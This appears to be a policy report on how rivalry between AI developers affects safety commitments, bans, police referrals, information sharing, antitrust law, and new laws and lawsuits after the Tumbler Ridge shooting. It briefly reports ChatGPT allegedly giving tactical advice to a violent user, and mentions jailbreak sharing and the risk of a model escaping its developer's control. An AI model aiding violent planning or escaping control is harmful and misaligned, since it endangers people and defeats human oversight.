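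A bigger problem is that every developer can make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three keep going, and each can cite the other two as its reason. As in the two-company game, they may all end up worse off than if they had slowed together. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators.

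Two companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said this hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents, InfoCom reports. So a rich company can slow down for some weeks even when no rule requires it. These cases don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on.

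People also disagree about how firm Anthropic's old commitment was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, which had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The essay concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

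A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer delays its work if necessary so that protections are ready in time. The commenter finds it strange to read that as containing an unstated exception for when other groups don't delay.

A developer's power to change its policy is different from an exception written into the policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic could not have trained past its own limits and claimed to be following its policy. It would first have had to change the policy publicly and take the criticism. OpenAI's clause requires something similar when OpenAI lowers its safeguards. But anyone who thought Anthropic had committed to stop regardless of what its rivals did was relying on a commitment that the company had warned it might withdraw.

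### Bans and police referrals

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old commitment both concern catastrophic harm. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The clause therefore gives OpenAI no basis for reporting fewer potential school shooters when a rival reports none.

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still affect some account bans. The framework lists three ways to argue that malicious users can't cause severe harm with a model: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring catches them in time, or only trusted people have access. Monitoring depends on automated and human detection and on enforcement against users. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards for biology because of a rival's model, it might review fewer suspicious conversations about pathogens and close fewer accounts.

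OpenAI and Anthropic don't need such a clause for everyday harm, because they can already change their own rules. Neither company lists rivals' conduct as a reason to change them, but neither would have to disclose it if a rival's laxer practice influenced a decision. OpenAI could make its referral threshold stricter or looser without meeting any of the four conditions. Its safeguards against a rare catastrophe therefore have weak formal protection from competitive pressure, and its rules for reporting a violent user have even less.

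A manager might informally apply the same logic when deciding whether to ban a user, since someone OpenAI bans can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. Sometimes the ban costs a subscription and prevents nothing, but switching takes a determined user time, and the competitor may catch them too.

The logic of these clauses fails for police referrals. If a man describes to ChatGPT how he plans to attack his former workplace, only OpenAI has that conversation. Its report is just as useful if a competitor never calls the police. If anything, the ease of switching chatbots is a reason to report him, since the police can still find him after he switches.

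## Joint pledges and shared warnings between rival developers

When a developer bans someone, that person can open an account with a rival the same day. The rival knows nothing about the ban and has to notice the danger itself, even if reviewers at the first company have already read weeks of the person's violent conversations. Organised groups may use several models from the start, and Nimmo and colleagues found that these groups may choose different models for different stages of an operation.

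No developer publishes figures on how often banned users move to a competitor. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ban just by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI failed to link it to the first, so a rival that had received only an email address would probably also have failed to identify the attacker.

### What developers could share

Developers could warn each other in several ways, and the most useful warnings about an individual are also the most intrusive.

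| What they could share | Example | Cost to privacy | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | The web address from which a group spreads malware | Low, unless the indicator points to a person's home | Several people may share an internet address, and offenders change theirs often |
| Signatures of known illegal images | A fingerprint of an abuse image | Low, because the fingerprint identifies an image and not a person | Rare, unless someone adds a lawful image to the database |
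| Patterns of abuse | A description of how a fraud ring splits its requests among accounts | Low, if it leaves out names and quotations | Harmless users may behave in a similar way |
| Identities | The name, email address or phone number of a banned user | High | A mistaken ban can follow someone to every other service |

Companies could better protect privacy when sharing identities by comparing hashed email addresses instead of the addresses themselves. A rival would then learn little about people who weren't its own customers, though this wouldn't help someone who was on the list by mistake.

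A list of dangerous users would also become less accurate when another company used it. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example sends a rival the names of the 81 planners and 5,000 harmless people left after human review, and everyone on the list tries to sign up there. Half of the planners use new contact details to avoid recognition, while nine in ten harmless people use their usual ones because they have nothing to hide. The rival recognises about 40 planners and 4,500 harmless people. The share of dangerous people falls from about one in 63 on the original list to about one in 110 among those the rival recognises.

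The result is better if the company shares only cases with strong evidence. With the stricter reviewers in the same example, the list would contain 54 planners and 500 harmless people. The rival would recognise 27 of the planners and 450 of the harmless people, so about one in 18 of the people it recognised would be a planner. It therefore makes sense to limit warnings about named people to cases serious enough for a police referral.

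A company that shares its bans with rivals would also have to share its corrections. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had passed its bans on to five rivals, it would have had to send each of them 42,000 corrections. If a rival missed one, the user could lose access to that rival's product without knowing where the accusation came from.

The police can connect a person's accounts at different companies without the companies sharing information with each other, but only if they already know about the person. For example, an officer who receives a referral from OpenAI can ask Anthropic or Google for the same person's records, using a warrant or, if someone's life is at risk, an emergency request.

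### What developers share now

Rival developers coordinate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). xAI is not a participant.

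The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member that discovers a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards) can warn the other members before offenders try it on their models. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats or testing models. By February 2026 members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

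This agreement doesn't cover most violent users. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A man who asks a chatbot in plain words how to find his former colleagues and where to buy a gun isn't attacking the model. Members may share information about "potential threat actors", but given the definition, this probably means people who attack AI systems. The Forum argues that a narrow scope is better because specific information is easier to act on and companies are more likely to keep taking part.

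Some members also cooperate against people who harm the companies themselves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers, in breach of the companies' terms of service. So rivals can work together to catch customers who break the rules when each company stands to lose. A stalker does much less harm to a developer unless the victim sues, which may help explain why there is no similar exchange about stalkers, though the companies have not given this as a reason.

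Developers also share some of what their threat intelligence teams find. OpenAI shares insights with partners "where appropriate", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, so OpenAI decides whom to tell about a case and how much. Any developer, including those outside the Forum, can read its published reports, but so can offenders.

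Cooperation has gone furthest against child sexual abuse. When OpenAI or Anthropic checks an upload against a database of known images, it benefits from others' work in finding those images. Companies also warn each other through a separate programme called Lantern. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, a company that detects exploitation first takes action on its own platform and can then share a signal, such as an account, a web address or a type of behaviour. These signals have contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that offenders exploit gaps between platforms.

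Lantern shows that companies can exchange warnings about accounts on a large scale, although the number of actions taken against accounts doesn't show how many were correct. A similar system for violence would be harder to run, because a person who describes a shooting may be planning one or writing fiction.

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it shares a list of banned or dangerous users with rivals, and the Forum's published categories do not mention one. Companies could be exchanging such warnings privately, but a user banned for planning violence can probably open an account with another developer that does not know about the ban.

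### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* explains that some reports name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Neither the accord nor the Forum includes all the main developers. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord.

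Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

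The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the companies face no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

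The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company promised that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before an outside audit was complete.

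The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments at length. They are about whether a company's technology "behaves as intended", which a chatbot can do even while its user plans a murder. None of them requires a company to flag users, close accounts or report threats.

A company could keep all of these promises without employing anyone to review violent conversations. OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user would not have broken them, and an auditor working only from the accord would have had no reason to examine that decision. The accord may strengthen safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because a company that monitors its models for biological and chemical threats will probably also look at what users ask. It does not change the developers' existing rules on everyday harm.

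The regular meetings may prove more useful, because the companies could use them to discuss standards for dangerous accounts. They would first have to consider which agreements between rivals are legal.

### Which agreements are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide a market, regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

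Two developers that promised not to sell their safest models below a certain price would be fixing prices, even if they meant well and spent the extra money on safety research. If one agreed to serve only businesses and the other only individuals, they would be dividing the market. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is risky even without a formal agreement, because it can help companies avoid competing. Felstead expects joint testing and sharing incident reports to cause much less trouble.

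Agreements to pause development are among the riskiest forms of safety cooperation, since a pause limits output. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because the companies have made no agreement |
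| Companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each company promises a common auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails | Still present, but the auditor's independence gives the companies a better defence |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Rival developers run less antitrust risk by sharing warnings than by discussing release timing, investment in training or the conditions for deploying a model. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about malicious uses, weaknesses in models and defensive techniques to sharing information about cyber threats, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Still, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division,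 declined to comment specifically on the joint effort against model copying but said that the division monitors the area.

Antitrust law is a weak reason not to warn a rival about a single dangerous account, provided the rival decides for itself what to do, because the warning contains no prices, release dates or business plans. A better reason is that sharing the warning could harm innocent users.

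### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies largely reached an illegal agreement on 12 September. That day Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that slower progress would give them less for their money.

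According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the alleged coordination to a July statement by senior employees of several developers, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

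The dates and statements are public, but it is harder to tell whether they amount to an agreement. Plaintiffs don't need a signed contract, because an understanding between competitors can be enough. But praising a proposal on the day it appears doesn't commit a company to a particular delay. Amodei had also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that the leaders had not yet settled the details. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 don't prove an agreement either, since each company could lawfully have decided to pause on its own.

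The suit concerns the speed of development, not bans or police referrals. It could still discourage cooperation on them, because a cautious company lawyer may prefer to avoid meetings with rivals altogether.

### Proposals to permit safety cooperation

Felstead proposes changing the law in two places. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge covered joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the distribution of a product. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a demonstrated danger, last a limited time and are open to review. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also calls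 the existing protection partial.

The other proposal is modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law that created an antitrust exemption for companies exchanging technical warnings about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about any "frontier model risk", and Felstead supports it. If Congress defined that phrase to mean only catastrophic harm, the exemption would not cover a warning about a possible school shooter.

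Government agencies could act faster than Congress. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The old guidelines presumed a joint venture lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. Felstead doubts that these limits would help the leading AI developers and would like new guidelines to expressly protect safety research. Such guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

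Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson expressed a similar worry, saying that regulation combined with an exemption sounds like "moat-digging". The danger is real because if the largest developers agreed that every chatbot must have human reviewers on duty day and night, they could easily afford it, while a competitor with ten employees might have to close.

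Another expert doubted that courts can weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected the defence. On a strict reading, developers would have to justify a joint pause by showing that it helped competition, for example by making possible a product that customers trusted, and could not justify it by showing that it made the public safer.

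### Would a common referral threshold be legal?

OpenAI has offered to help develop common referral practices. A shared threshold for referrals would not fix prices or limit how many models a company releases, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But some users choose a chatbot partly for its privacy, and developers that agree on when to give chats to the police are also agreeing on how much privacy to offer.

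In the dispute over data retention, business customers would have had much less leverage to win better terms if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in June to keep records for 30 days. A joint retention rule would therefore be easier to challenge than a joint referral threshold, which would directly affect far fewer people.

Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing on a minimum standard. For example, they might all report a user who names a victim and has a weapon, while each company remained free to report other cases. They could invite smaller developers, police and privacy groups to help write the standard, and each developer could apply it separately to its own users. Agreeing that every developer must refuse anyone on a shared list would be riskier, because competitors who jointly turn a customer away may face a claim that they organised a boycott.

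Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says how it would treat a planned collaboration. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. A favourable letter would not bind a court, though a judge might find it persuasive. A law that set the threshold would protect developers better, because they would be following the same rule without having agreed on it among themselves.

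## Laws and lawsuits that set a common minimum

When a law sets a minimum for every developer, a careful company loses fewer customers to a careless one, because the careless one has to follow the rule too. Fines and damages instead leave each company free to choose how careful to be, but make carelessness more expensive.

The invented game between a strict and a lax company gives an idea of how much more expensive being lax has to become. Being lax was more profitable when a company could expect incidents to cost it 1, and being strict was more profitable, whatever the rival did, once that cost passed 3. A fine therefore has to add more than 2 to the expected cost. If regulators catch one lax company in ten, the fine must exceed 20, but if they catch half of them, it only has to exceed 4. A regulator that inspects companies often can therefore set much smaller fines to the same effect.

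The rules that now exist, or that governments have proposed, ask for quite different things.

| Kind of rule | Main example | Does it cover a user who plans a shooting? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report users | US law on child sexual abuse material | No |
| Duty to run safeguards | Canada's Bill C-34, which is not yet law | Yes, but the company must interrupt the chat, not call the police |
| Duty to publish promises and keep them | California's SB 53, and federal law against deceptive business practices | SB 53 does not; deception law might, if the company promised to act |
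| Liability after harm | The lawsuits against OpenAI | Courts have not decided |

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Online services have one firm duty under US federal law to report users. A service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly and wilfully fail to do so, and up to $1 million after that.

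The statute explicitly does not require companies to search for the material. One reason is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If the government ordered a company to search its users' files, the company might count as the government's agent, and a court could throw out the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic search uploads anyway, which is why they have so much to report.

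This duty works fairly well because the images are illegal and software can recognise known ones. By contrast, writing a story about a school shooting is legal, and a reviewer can't use a database to check whether the writer intends to carry one out.

For threats of violence, federal law mostly lets companies decide whether to report. The Stored Communications Act limits what communications services may disclose about their customers. It allows them to give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it, but it doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic's standard for emergency disclosures uses nearly the same words.

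The act may not cover chatbots. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding came in a dispute over whether to keep chat logs secret, so the question is far from settled. But the definition of a provider used in the duty to report child abuse material comes from the same body of law. If courts decide that chatbots do not meet that definition, a developer could argue that it has no duty to report. Congress could prevent this by naming chatbots in the statute.

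Lawmakers who wanted a similar duty for violence would have to define which threats companies must report. They could require a report whenever a user names a target, a means and a time, which would be easy for companies and courts to apply. But OpenAI stopped requiring those details because that test was too narrow. A broader rule, such as reporting any user who seems dangerous, would catch more cases but would leave the decision with each company's reviewers, much as it is now.

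### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, arguing that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill would create safety duties for social media and chatbots and a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them. It would be among the first Canadian statutes to put direct safety duties on chatbot operators, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

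According to the Mondaq version of Osler's summary, the bill covers chatbots that the public can use, that converse in a human-like way, and that can simulate a relationship over several sessions. A chatbot must also have more users than a threshold that regulations will set, unless the cabinet names it individually. ChatGPT and Claude easily fit this description. A model that a bank runs only for its own staff probably doesn't, because the public can't use it.

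The most relevant duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and where the user can talk to a person. For example, if a man types at 3 a.m. that he is going to stab his brother, a link to an office that opens at nine would not be enough.

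OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will end some conversations about violence. The bill would require its rivals to do something similar, so a user who disliked the interruptions could not avoid them by switching to another large chatbot. But the bill might miss people who disguise their plans. The duty starts when a user expresses an intention, and the Tumbler Ridge user wrote scenarios, which might not count.

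Bill C-34 does not appear to require police reports. According to Osler's summary, social media companies must describe their criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police about content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury, and must publish statistics on those notifications. A company with no such process could say so and still comply. The summary lists this requirement for social media companies, but chatbot operators must file safety plans too. If those plans had to include the same information, Canadians could for the first time compare AI developers' thresholds for notifying the police.

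The bill also imposes no general duty to search for harmful content, although regulations may require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. In practice, a chatbot needs some automated screening to recognise a dangerous conversation and interrupt it, but the software could do this during the chat without any employee reading it.

The penalties are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The regulator could impose up to C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum rises to C$20 million or 5% for offences. Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026, so 3% would be just over $1 billion.

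None of this is in force. The bill passed second reading on 29 October, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, an article in the conservative outlet Rebel News. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that on 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and go through the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

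Even if the bill passes, much of it will depend on regulations that have not been written. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations, and rejects as implausible one MP's claim that settling them all would have taken a 1,500-page bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects the changes to be several years away. Until then, OpenAI's commitments to Canada remain voluntary, and Canadian law does not require its rivals to match them.

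### The objection about private chats

Michael Geist objected to this kind of law before the bill existed. In early 2026, ministers were considering whether to revive the Online Harms Act, an earlier bill that had died the year before, and extend it to chatbots. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that the Act dealt with harmful posts that spread to a large audience. Normally only the user and the company see what someone types to a chatbot, which makes it more like a private message.

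The old bill exempted private messages and said that companies didn't have to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse. Geist points out that the government had relied on both limits to argue that the bill was constitutional. The government had added them after a 2021 proposal for monitoring and rapid reports to the police drew heavy criticism from people who warned that companies would report too much and that lawful speech would come under surveillance. Geist would prefer a law that makes AI companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

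A few days earlier, McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had published *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes. *Scoping AI Chatbots* argued for including chatbots and urged ministers to act immediately, citing Tumbler Ridge and the sexualised images that people had made with Grok. The Grok case is the better answer to Geist, because Grok itself generated the images.

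Geist's argument is therefore strong against a law that makes companies read and report private chats, but much weaker against one that regulates what a chatbot says back. Bill C-34 is mostly the second kind of law. It keeps the exemption for private messages on social media, and its main duties on chatbots concern their answers and the crisis interruption. It still raises constitutional questions, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages.

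Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told CKOM that the bill could be an important first step, depending on how the details are worked out. For misuse, the most important detail is whether chatbot companies will have to publish their criteria for referring users to police and the number of referrals they make. Such a requirement would meet much of Geist's demand for transparency without requiring companies to make more reports to police.

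### State laws on frontier AI

Three US states have passed laws that make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a trade publication. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

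In 2023, an AI developer that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The same maximum applies to false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

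However, the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 therefore punishes a developer that quietly falls short of its promise more readily than one that openly promises less. A developer with OpenAI's adjustment clause could lower a safeguard because of a rival and still comply with its framework, if the clause is part of the framework that the law covers. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for these companies. It would be about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

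SB 53 doesn't cover ordinary account enforcement. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack would not meet either threshold. The incident must also involve something such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's framework for the law covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, none of which concerns reporting violent users.

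Illinois's law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. The other two lack this requirement. An auditor raises the chance that someone notices a broken promise, which in the game has the same effect as a larger fine. Audits would be even more useful if the auditor could examine bans and police referrals, but a framework about catastrophic risk gives it little reason to do so.

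### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can examine promises about everyday harm that the state laws leave out. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead.

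In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These demands show what the agency is interested in, but they don't establish that either company did anything wrong.

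OpenAI says it will notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Suppose its reviewers found 300 such cases in a quarter and reported 200. The statement would be false for the other 100, and a parent who had chosen ChatGPT partly because of that statement could reasonably feel misled. If Anthropic did the same, accusing it of deception would be much harder, because its policies only say that it *may* act.

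Deception law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A developer can remove the legal risk by changing "will" to "may", which makes users no safer. A law that requires a minimum promise avoids this problem. The agency can also act against practices it considers unfair, even if a company has promised nothing, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits.

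The same law also protects users from too much reporting. If a company told users that it shared chats with the police only when someone's life was in danger, and then reported a user over a threat to property, it could have deceived that user. A developer has to make its privacy policy consistent with its safety promises, because the agency can hold it to both.

For a first offence, the agency usually gets an order forbidding the practice, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. An early case against an AI developer might therefore cost it little at first but expose it to large fines for breaking any later promise.

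Users can sometimes sue over broken promises too. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many claims over what their users post. In a 2025 case against Google and TikTok, plaintiffs argued that Section 230 doesn't protect companies that break their own promises, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok must face US claims over content moderation, plaintiffs say* (2025). The federal appeals court that covers California had accepted a similar argument in a 2024 case against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies and allegedly did neither. The court let the misrepresentation claims go ahead but not the claims that the app was a defective product.

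The Yolo decision could help a customer who relied on a developer's promise to ban someone. It is less useful to the people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, who were not relying on OpenAI's usage policy. Their lawyers need to show that OpenAI had a duty regardless of what it promised.

### The suits over Tumbler Ridge

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Their claims include negligence and product liability, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints on 2 September. British Columbia followed on 21 September, as Mall (2026) reports in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*.

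The claims rest on two separate duties. The first is a duty to warn, under which OpenAI should have told the police because its staff had allegedly concluded that the user posed a credible threat to real people. The second is a duty to make a safe product, on the theory that ChatGPT should not have helped a violent user plan. Even if ChatGPT had refused every request, OpenAI might still have had to report what it knew, and a police report would not excuse tactical advice that the chatbot had already given.

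People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception in California comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. The state's supreme court ruled that a therapist who knows a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI is not a therapist, and the user does not appear to have named any victim at the school in the banned chats, whereas the woman in *Tarasoff* was identifiable. But the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's product helped, while a therapist only listens to the patient.

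Canadian law offers a similar route. The lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer explains in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that someone who creates or controls a source of danger can have a duty to warn people foreseeably at risk. She calls this theory real but difficult, and says applying it to an AI company is new. The province's own claim mostly seeks money from OpenAI for public costs such as a replacement school, much as the province has sought costs from opioid manufacturers.

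OpenAI's main defence so far is that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases, and it has filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports its argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that much of the evidence about what caused the attack is in Canada, where a California court can't compel it. OpenAI's arguments suggest it may later claim that other institutions knew about the user and failed to act.

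OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the shooting suit, but the province wants it to stay in the United States. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) describes the province's November argument that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of the company's internal review, is in the United States. Both sides are partly right, because the evidence about what OpenAI decided is in California and the evidence about whether a warning would have stopped the attack is in Canada. Money may also matter, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motions by 5 December.

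The September complaints also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation to tell the police. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and denies that political or public relations factors played any role. The plaintiffs allege that the company was protecting its reputation, which is a different motive from racing a competitor. If the cases go ahead, witnesses may have to answer questions about the company's motives under oath.

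The public will see more of the chat logs before then. In the December order, the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of them secret and allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. CityNews reports that the judge noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The order gives other developers one more reason to expect that a missed case will become public, whatever the court decides about OpenAI.

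### Florida's suit and the question of duty

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI and Altman. Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The trade-practice and misrepresentation counts, half of the total, rest on what OpenAI told the public. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

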